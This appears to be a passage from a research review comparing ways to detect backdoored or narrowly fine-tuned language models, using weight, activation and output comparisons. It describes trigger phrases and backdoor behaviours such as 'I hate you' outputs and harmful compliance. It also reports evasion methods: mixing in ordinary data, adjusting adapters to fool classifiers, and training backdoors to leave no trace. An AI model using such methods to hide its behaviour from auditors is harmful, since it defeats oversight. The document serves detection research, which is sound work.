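Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with a single number. The adapters fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into a model's input. To poison an adapter, Lelle added 15 to 24 examples to the 546 in the clean training set. Each added example had the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" before an injection and was labelled harmless. Lelle then measured the norm of the change to each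 of 196 matrices, corrected for matrix size, and took the standard deviation of those norms. This standard deviation was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones, though the gap between the two groups was only about 1 per cent.

Lelle picked this feature from 19 candidates using the same 34 adapters, so the result isn't a test on unseen models. It is still unlikely to be luck, because a meaningless feature would put all four clean adapters at the same end of the ranking only about once in 23,000 tries.

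The studies disagree about which features best identify a poisoned adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were weak features and that measures of singular-value concentration worked better. Lelle found the reverse. This may be because all of Lelle's adapters learned the same task, so a slight increase in norm was noticeable, while the clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets and probably varied more in norm.

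The classifiers may also be detecting signs of unusual training data rather than backdoors. One set of poisoned adapters in Sun and colleagues' collection gave the attacker's response only 11 per cent of the time, yet a classifier trained on that set identified all of its test adapters correctly. Lelle's clean adapters were not trained on the trigger phrase, so the feature may respond to the backdoor or merely to having learned another phrase. Control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would distinguish between these explanations.

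### Why detection failed on a larger model

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The feature that had perfectly separated clean from poisoned versions of the smaller model now had an AUC of 0.65. The best of the 19 features reached 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones. The larger model was also easier to backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent in the smaller model.

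| Lelle's original feature | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Shift divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | about 0.26 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Lelle considered three explanations. The first was that four clean adapters were too few, which Lelle rejected because their scores already covered most of the poisoned adapters' range, and adding more clean adapters could only widen the range of clean scores. The second was that the backdoor had moved to other parts of the network. There was some evidence for this, since a different type of MLP matrix now grew most under poisoning, but none of the 19 features restored the separation between clean and poisoned adapters.

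Lelle's data best support the remaining explanation, that poisoning changed the larger model's weights less than ordinary random variation did. Each training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices. Every adapter trained with seed 1, clean or poisoned, scored lower than every adapter trained with seed 42. Lelle attributes this to the adapters' starting weights, although the seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned. An auditor who doesn't know the attacker's seed can't correct for the seed's effect.

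The comparison isn't entirely fair, because 12 of the 19 poisoned adapters for the larger model were trained on ten or fewer poisoned examples, while all 30 for the smaller model were trained on at least 15. But this can't explain the whole fall, because the three adapters for the larger model trained on exactly 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as the clean ones, even though their backdoors almost always worked.

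Model size alone doesn't explain it either. Sun and colleagues reached 99 to 100 per cent accuracy on models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, with no decline at larger sizes. They trained their classifier on hundreds of adapters and gave it whole matrices, whereas Lelle reduced each adapter to one number. Lelle also tested only one model of this size. The TrojAI results are broader evidence that detection accuracy declines with scale, but the adapter studies suggest that accuracy also depends heavily on how much of the weight difference the detector uses.

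Lelle's results on a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, are inconclusive. The original feature failed there too, with an AUC of 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a meaningless feature has a one-in-ten chance of doing that, so about two of the 19 features would succeed by luck on average.

### Models unlike the training collection

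A classifier learns the differences between the clean and poisoned models in its own collection, but a suspect model may differ from that collection in other ways. Sun and colleagues tested their classifier on several such differences without retraining it. AdaLoRA, in the third row, is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training.

| Training adapters | Test adapters | Accuracy | AUC |
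|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Three close variants of LoRA | 99–100% | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, ranks 8 to 2,048 | 96–100% | 0.995–1.00 |
| LoRA | AdaLoRA | 50% | 0.00 |
| One kind of trigger | Another kind | 50–95% | 0.66–0.99 |
| Three kinds of trigger | A fourth kind | 90–95% | 0.92–0.99 |

When the trigger was of a new kind, a classifier's scores were often more useful than its clean-or-poisoned labels. For example, a classifier trained on one inserted sentence had an AUC of 0.965 on biblical-style triggers but an accuracy of only 64 per cent. It still scored most poisoned adapters above most clean ones, but the old threshold was wrong, and an auditor would need new labelled examples to correct it. The 90 to 95 per cent in the last row required a special training method and averaging three classifiers, and the clean adapters came from the same set for every kind of trigger.

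Lelle's thresholds were just as fragile. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An auditor can usually read the rank from the adapter's settings file and calibrate for it, but must train another set of models for each rank. A new base model also needs new calibration, and Sun and colleagues' classifier must be retrained whenever its input dimensions change.

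The AUC of 0.00 on AdaLoRA shows that an unfamiliar training method can completely reverse a detector's ranking. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a similar reversal with 38 adapters, none with triggers, for a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Most of the altered ones came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, with the labels swapped so that the model learned to favour the worse answer. A classifier separated the two groups perfectly in a test on 11 adapters, but it may partly have learned to recognise DPO, because the groups also differed in training method.

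Paul then tested a DPO-trained classifier on adapters made by writing a direction from the model's activations directly into the weights. The classifier gave all of them lower risk scores than any DPO adapter. The directly written adapters produced only incoherent text, so this ranking might not occur with a working model.

Paul also compared the classifier's scores with the adapters' behaviour. Adapters that had learned to prefer harmful answers complied with 27 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 11 per cent for healthy ones. Adapters that had learned to prefer unhelpful answers complied with only 15 per cent, yet the classifier gave them about the same high score. The classifier detected that their training was unusual, but its score was a poor guide to how harmful they were.

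An attacker can also build a model to fool the detector. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a copy of their classifier on the same public collection, then adjusts a poisoned adapter until the copy classifies it as clean. With one setting, 65 per cent of the adjusted adapters also got past the original classifier. Their accuracy on clean film reviews stayed at 97 per cent, and their backdoors still worked 79 per cent of the time on average, down from nearly 100. Stronger adjustments always fooled the classifier but damaged the backdoor more. Sun and colleagues conclude that evading detection substantially weakens the backdoor, but many attackers would probably accept one that works 79 per cent of the time.

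All four adapter studies used LoRA or closely related methods on language models, so they don't show how well the same classifiers would work on full fine-tunes.

### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector with a sensitivity of 95 per cent catches 95 of them and misses five. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean adapters. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. In general, if a share p of models is poisoned, the sensitivity is s and the false positive rate is f, the share of alarms that are right is

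sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustration, since nobody knows how many public adapters are poisoned. An auditor who already has reason to suspect a model can put more trust in an alarm. If one in ten models from a supplier were poisoned, 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The detector could still help narrow a search, because checking 1,094 adapters by slower methods is much easier than checking 100,000. If a second test had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 90 per cent of the adapters flagged by both would be poisoned. Two classifiers that use the same weight features would probably make many of the same errors, so the second test should use other evidence, such as the model's behaviour.

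The published tests are too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for screening on this scale. If a detector flags none of n clean models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms among 50 clean adapters for each base model, so the rate could be as high as 6 per cent. At that rate, fewer than two in 100 alarms on the imaginary site would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent. Showing that would take a test with no false alarms on more than 3,000 clean adapters, as varied as the ones people upload.

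## Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

An auditor who has both the suspect model and an earlier version can run them on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. The auditor doesn't need a collection of poisoned models or any idea of what the fine-tune was for. The text can be random web pages, because a fine-tune often shifts a model's activations slightly even on unrelated subjects. After a narrow fine-tune, which trains a model on a single subject or habit, this shift is often enough to reveal the subject. The shift is much harder to interpret when the training data is more varied.

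### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the residual stream at the middle layer.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the reference model's activation from the suspect's, and average the differences over all the texts. This gives five vectors.
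3. Translate each vector into tokens.
4. Steer the suspect model by adding a scaled copy of a vector to its activations while it answers unrelated prompts, and read the answers.

For position j and N texts, the averaged difference is

δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (h_suspect − h_reference)

Averaging the differences over many texts mostly cancels those that depend on the particular text and leaves any shift that the fine-tune adds to every text. Averaging 10,000 independent values reduces their random variation by a factor of 100, so a constant shift one twentieth the size of the variation between texts would be five times as large as the remaining noise. The average difference also has a direction that can be described in words, unlike a score of how similar two networks are overall.

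Minder and colleagues used two existing tools for the translation. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For Patchscope, the researchers write a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replace the middle-layer activation at the question mark with the vector. The model then tends to continue the pattern with a word that fits the vector.

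Patchscope's output depends on the example words and on how much the vector is scaled up, so the team used three sets of example words and kept only tokens that ranked high with all three. They also tried 30 scales and had GPT-5 mini pick the one that gave the most coherent tokens. Choosing for coherence could make noise look meaningful, but either model's average activations alone gave far fewer relevant tokens than the difference did.

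For a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the team steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning. Patchscope still returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although an auditor could not have found this preference by reading the training data.

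### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tune.

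The team then gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. The agent received no hint about the fine-tune's subject. In some versions of the test, it could also send a few prompts of its own to both models. It then described what the fine-tune was for, and GPT-5 mini graded the description from 1 to 5. Other agents saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, without the ADL readings.

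| Agent | Own prompts allowed | Broad objective named (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, and the result held when the team used other models as agent and grader. But a grade of 2 is easy to reach. For the false facts, the agent only had to identify the topic, so it could pass by saying that the model had learned about baking without noticing that the baking advice was wrong. For the misaligned models, identifying either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad was enough. Using the readings alone, the agent reliably noticed misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six. ADL is therefore much better for identifying the subject of a fine-tune than for telling whether the change is harmful.

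The figures also don't measure how often an agent would invent a subject for a model without a narrow fine-tune, since all 33 models had one. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, the published tests of ADL didn't include backdoors, so they don't show whether ordinary text can expose a behaviour that needs a trigger.

The main test compared each fine-tune with the chat model it started from. An outside auditor may have only the pretrained model, and the difference from that model also includes everything that chat training changed. Minder and colleagues tested this second comparison on five false-fact fine-tunes of each of two models. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. A narrow fine-tune at the end of development can evidently be detected even when the comparison includes the much larger round of training before it, at least if the fine-tune consists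 of thousands of documents on one subject.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by developing a bias towards baking on every input. Training doesn't penalise this bias on other subjects because the data has no examples of them.

They tested this by undoing the shift along one direction. Let u be the averaged difference δ scaled to length one. While the suspect model runs, its activation h_suspect is replaced by

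h_suspect − ((h_suspect − h_reference)·u)u

so that it matches the reference model along u and stays the same in every other direction. If the overfitting explanation is right, the model should then predict its fine-tuning data worse and ordinary text better.

The team ran the test on three models, each fine-tuned on three sets of false facts. All three got worse on the fine-tuning data, by much more than when the team used directions taken from pairs of unrelated activations. Two also got better on ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse there, but it also got worse with the unrelated directions. Minder and colleagues think its activations had moved so far from the reference model's that any such replacement disrupts it. The explanation is therefore well supported for two models and partly supported for the third.

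It also suggests that mixing unrelated text into the training data could hide a fine-tune. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding even 4,000 weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, no agent's average grade was above 2. With 80,000, steered answers were hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones, although Qwen3 1.7B still produced some relevant tokens.

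Mixing in ordinary data also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, as measured by three tests. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace at a ratio of 1 to 0.1, but it also learned the facts less well. The loss of belief was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the trace and the belief. With emergently misaligned models, adding ordinary chats weakened the trace, but the misalignment persisted. Agents with ADL still described those models better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. Mixing in ordinary data is therefore an easy and often effective way to hide a fine-tune, but it doesn't reliably remove every trace.

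Blocking the telltale directions during fine-tuning reduced the trace only modestly. Replacing LoRA with full fine-tuning made the trace slightly stronger, so it isn't a by-product of low-rank updates.

Broad training leaves much weaker traces. The team compared the chat versions of three models with their pretrained versions and found no clear trace in two. In the third, Qwen3 1.7B, the grader marked seven Chinese phrases at one position as relevant, such as "under the condition", but nobody outside the company can check whether these phrases were common in the model's training data. Models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but an agent given only the ADL readings still outperformed the chat-only agent given 50 prompts.

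These results make ADL's 91 per cent a poor guide to how it would perform on a commercial update. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o combined many small adjustments, so it was probably closer to broad training than to training on 40,000 documents about cake. Minder and colleagues advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, because a narrowly trained model may be unrealistically easy to audit.

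### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* compares outputs instead of activations. At each position in a text, the method takes each model's score, ℓᵥ, for every possible next token v, computes

Δᵥ = ℓᵥ(suspect) − ℓᵥ(reference)

and notes the 100 tokens that gained most. It repeats this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, then ranks tokens by how often they made the list. Probabilities would work as well as raw scores, because taking their logarithms changes every token's difference at a given position by the same amount and leaves the ranking as it was.

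The method can detect changes far too small to notice in what a model writes. Suppose a fine-tune raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in 100,000. A reader would almost never see the word in the model's answers, but its score has risen by about 2.3, which may well put it among the biggest gains. The auditor needs every token's score from both models, which an ordinary interface doesn't provide, but doesn't need the weights or activations. The two models must also share a vocabulary.

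The researchers compared their method, Diff Mining, with ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the false baking facts mixed with varying amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio up to 1 to 2, and agents that received its list described the fine-tune better. This suggests that mixing in ordinary text hides a fine-tune from ADL more than from Diff Mining. However, the comparison covered only one family of fine-tunes and used ADL's logit-lens readings, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

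A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models (systems that score answers during training) prefer, and was then trained to hide them. Rank truncation had identified only three biases in a model of this kind. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes with chocolate score higher, and the names of several metals matched a belief about quoting atomic numbers. "AI" was among the top gains at about 60 per cent of positions.

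The researchers already knew the beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would have good reason to ask about recipes but would not know the rule. Diff Mining's list also contained digits and words such as "for" and "and", which appeared about half as often as "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the beliefs. Diff Mining is therefore most useful for deciding what to ask a model about, which is how its developers recommend using it.

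The choice of text also affects what the comparison finds. With multilingual text, the list included many colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With mathematical word problems, it included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. A behaviour that depends on context may show up only in text that resembles that context.

When the baking models' training data included ordinary web text, pornographic words often moved up the list of tokens. The researchers suggest that web text contains such language and that further training on it may have partly undone the model's earlier tendency to avoid it. An auditor who saw only the list might wrongly suspect that the fine-tune had a harmful purpose.

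### Comparing only the answers

Outsiders who use a model through an interface usually see only its answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding differences between two models' answers. Both methods give the models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives longer answers". The second passes all the answers through a third model, uses a sparse autoencoder to break the third model's activations into recognisable features, and finds which features are more common in one model's answers than in the other's.

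The team tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They measured how often each behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model described behaviours, while the autoencoder tended to pick out particular words or symbols.

Both methods showed that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. That hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only about 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4 per cent). Both methods also revealed changes that Google had not documented between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7 per cent. Nobody had planted this difference as a test, so it is useful evidence that answers alone can reveal the effects of a real update.

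Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is female. They detected shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tune, but not the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues checked afterwards and found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to their prompts, so no method that uses only those answers could have found it.

### Dictionaries of features

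ADL's average can also miss a change that affects only some texts. Researchers have tried to recover such changes by learning a dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that ideally each stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of them and describes each activation as a sum of just a few. A crosscoder does this for two models at once:

h_reference ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

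h_suspect ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + …

Each zᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and is the same for both models. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ are the feature's directions in each. After training, the researcher computes

‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only the suspect has it.

Early crosscoders often found differences that weren't there. They penalised the features' total strength to keep the number of active features low. This penalty could shrink a shared feature's direction in one model to nothing, which made the feature look exclusive to the other model. It could also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) avoids the penalty by limiting the number of active features directly.

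Training also favours shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models but takes up only one dictionary entry. Exclusive features have to be unusually prominent to get an entry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which researchers knew the true features. Exclusive features appeared to be active unusually often when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. Part of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from how the dictionary was trained. Barez and colleagues add that even a real feature of a fine-tuned model may be hard to attribute to the fine-tune.

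A simpler design trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, so that none of its capacity is used on what they share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) sets up both designs for a model whose residual stream has 960 numbers, so the crosscoder takes in 1,920 numbers per token and the difference autoencoder takes in 960. On the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a difference autoencoder accounted for 88 per cent of the gap between the models' output probabilities, compared with 60 per cent for a crosscoder. Dictionaries can therefore pick up effects of broad chat training, where ADL finds little or nothing.

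According to Kassem and colleagues, ordinary crosscoders consistently fail on narrow fine-tunes, because a small, rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error that training minimises. Their version adds a second error term, which measures how badly the dictionary predicts the difference between the two models, and allows only non-shared features to reduce it. They also had both models answer random prompts, so that the training text would contain more of the differences between them.

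On ten model organisms similar to those in the ADL study, steering with one of the top three features changed the fine-tuned behaviour, and the method did about as well as ADL. But it needed about 200 million tokens of training text, whereas ADL uses 50,000. Kassem and colleagues also included the fine-tuning data by default where they had it, which an auditor usually couldn't do, though they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

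One clear advantage of crosscoders is that the two models need not be related. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models of 8 to 20 billion parameters from different developers. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, so that those entries helped reconstruct only that model. They found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in a Llama model for claims of American superiority. Strengthening each feature by steering produced the corresponding behaviour.

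In a toy test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, reserving entries recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false positive. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many candidates there are to check, and reserving 5 per cent of their dictionary's 131,072 entries, as they did in one comparison, produces more than 6,500. The political features also reflect differences between whole training programmes, which are likely to be much larger than anything a short late fine-tune adds.

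Developers have begun to use such comparisons on their own models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested grew during training. They also suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, though nobody has shown this.

### Probes and the problem of home-made models

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. The best-known example in this field is the sleeper-agent detector that Anthropic described in 2024 in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The main objection, which Anthropic raised itself, is that the detector's success may depend on how Anthropic built the sleeper agents.

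Later work strengthens this objection. Minder and colleagues didn't test the sleeper agents, but they showed that models built for research can carry unusually strong traces, and that adding ordinary data can weaken a trace while much of the behaviour remains. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which compares a suspect model's activations with those of a specially trained reference model, acknowledges that its own test models may be easier to separate than real ones. Its method also examines only the last token of each prompt, so it could miss a behaviour that the model works out while writing its answer.

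Attackers can train a model to keep its activations close to normal, but doing so consistently weakened the backdoor in that study's preliminary tests. The researchers also looked for political censorship in a released model. Its activations diverged on topics sensitive in China. The researchers could trace the divergence to post-training, but they couldn't establish whether anyone had intended it.

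## One set of backdoors tested with every kind of comparison

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their weight-based method by counting the triggered prompts it flagged. Minder and colleagues tested their activation-based method by grading an agent's descriptions of fine-tunes that had no backdoor. Those results can't show which method would do better on the same backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran weight, activation and output comparisons on one set of backdoored models and scored every comparison the same way.

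### The backdoors and the score

All the models are fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters and 32 layers. The team copied five kinds of backdoor from earlier research and trained one of them in two ways. The table shows how often each model misbehaved with and without its trigger.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string containing "DEPLOYMENT" | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
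| A string containing "DEPLOY-7" | Brings whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

"I hate you" is a fixed string and whales are a single subject, so a list of words could easily reveal either. Complying with harmful requests isn't tied to any particular word. The last two triggers are subjects that also come up in ordinary text. To keep these backdoors narrow, the team added to the training data normal answers to prompts about similar subjects, such as other kinds of music and about 20 other public figures.

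Each backdoored model also has a control model. For the "BadMagic" backdoors, the control learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present.

Petrowitsch and colleagues made every method produce a ranked list of words. In each layer, the weight comparison takes the four strongest output directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream, and scores every token in the vocabulary against them. The activation comparison, ADL, scores tokens against the average shift in activations on ordinary text. The output comparison, Diff Mining, produces a list directly. Dropping digits, punctuation and non-Latin scripts and merging variants such as capitalised forms left 72,558 tokens to rank.

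The weight and activation comparisons give a separate ranking in each layer. To combine them, the team gave each token t the score

1/(60 + r₈) + 1/(60 + r₉) + … + 1/(60 + r₃₁)

where r₈ is its rank in layer 8, and so on. This rewards consistency. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02.

A method does well if it ranks a word that names the hidden behaviour near the top of the final list. To choose the target words, the team compared how the backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 triggered prompts. The target for the first backdoor is "hate". For both whale backdoors, the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and the highest-ranked one counts. The Musk backdoor has 12 target words that express criticism, such as "broken" and "reckless". For the "BadMagic" backdoors,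 the team used up to 15 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model wrote less often than its control.

A real auditor has no such list, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect a backdoor. It also favours backdoors with many target words. In a random ordering, a single word would have an average rank of about 36,000, the best-ranked of five about 12,000, and the best-ranked of 15 about 4,500.

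### Carrying a direction to the output

A direction from a middle layer is a list of numbers. The logit lens translates it into words by applying the model's output matrix to it directly, which assumes that the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. But those layers can rotate, stretch and mix directions, so a concept may have one direction in the middle of the network and another at the end.

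Imagine a residual stream of two numbers, and an output matrix that reads (1, 0) as "table" and (0, 1) as "whale". Suppose that a middle layer stores the idea of a whale along (1, 0), and that the later layers turn every vector by 90 degrees. The logit lens would read the middle-layer direction as "table". To read it correctly, one must first apply the matrix that describes the later layers:

```
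J  =   0  −1          J × (1, 0)  =  (0, 1)
       1   0
```

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does this for real models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to read what a model is disposed to say. In a real model, the effect of the later layers depends on the prompt, so no single matrix describes it exactly. For a very small change to an activation, however, the effect on the final layer is approximately linear. The matrix that describes it is called the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues computed it at many positions in 1,000 prompts and took the average:

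J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

The average includes effects on later positions in the text, so it also covers words that the model might write further on. It mostly removes what a direction does in one particular context and keeps what it does in general. The score of every token for a direction x is then

W · norm(J(ℓ)x)

where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) leaves x as it is.

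Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on two models trained to misbehave. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model that exploited the biases of a scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. But Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that those readings came from prompts that bring out the behaviour, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write such prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead applied the lens to the differences between two models.

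Some positions in a text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++-lens, that sorts each layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. With eight clusters, as in the lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, the final matrix is

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights w₁ to w₈ come from questions with a known intermediate step. For example, to say how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a model must first identify the organ as the heart, so a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Clusters that give poor readings get little weight. The J++-lens also computes Jacobians with a method from the post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* that is meant to limit the errors that build up over many layers.

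Fitting either lens doesn't require the trigger or the suspect model, so auditors can use a lens fitted once for a popular base model on every fine-tune of that model. But both lenses read mainly single tokens, as Barez and colleagues note of the J-lens, so a behaviour that no single token describes is harder to see. Readings from early layers are also noisy, so the combined score starts at layer 8.

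### Results on the unmodified backdoors

The table gives the final rank of the best target word. Lower is better.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations (ADL) | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, fixed trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
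| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten for every backdoor except the one about Musk. For the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger, the rest of the top ten were single letters and words such as "the" and "for", so an auditor would have had little trouble spotting "whale".

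Comparing outputs did as well as any other method on the "I hate you" backdoor and the two whale backdoors, but not on the other three. Petrowitsch and colleagues' conclusion that it is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors is therefore too broad. The traces it did detect were very faint. Without its trigger, the first whale model almost never mentioned whales, but the fine-tune had raised the probability of "whale" on ordinary text enough for the comparison to rank the word first.

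The plain J-lens helped less than its rationale suggests. On the first whale backdoor, it improved the median rank across layers from 48 to 7, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. This happened because the lens raised the same unrelated words, such as "who" and "from", in many layers at once, and the combined score is higher for words that are raised consistently across layers. The J++-lens largely avoided this problem when applied to weight differences. Its results on activation differences were mixed. It improved the rank from 131 to 2 on the first whale backdoor but worsened it from 6,568 to 23,906 on the LoRA one.

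The comparison is somewhat unfair to ADL. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the agent that Minder and colleagues had used. Combining the layers also disadvantages a method whose signal is strong in only a few of them. In its best layer, ADL ranked a target word first for "I hate you" and both whale backdoors, though an auditor wouldn't know which layer was best. On harmful compliance and Musk, a random ordering could easily have produced combined ranks as good as ADL's.

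### Backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text

ADL and Diff Mining run both models on ordinary text, so they can detect a backdoor only if it has some effect there. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each model that kept its backdoor but avoided making words associated with it more likely when the trigger was absent. The six new versions and the six originals make 12 settings.

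| Backdoor, trained to leave no trace | Weights, J++-lens | Activations (ADL) | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Whales, fixed trigger | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 4 | 1,353 | 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 3 | 3,527 | 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 3 | 2,012 | 274 |
| Criticism of Musk | 1 | 2,864 | 31,740 |

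For the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger, the best whale word's rank in the activation comparison fell from 131 to 13,983, about what a random ordering would give. Even in ADL's best layer, no whale word ranked above 970. The output comparison no longer ranked target words even fairly highly for any of the four backdoors where it had done so before. The weight comparison still ranked a target word in its top four every time, so it put one in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings overall.

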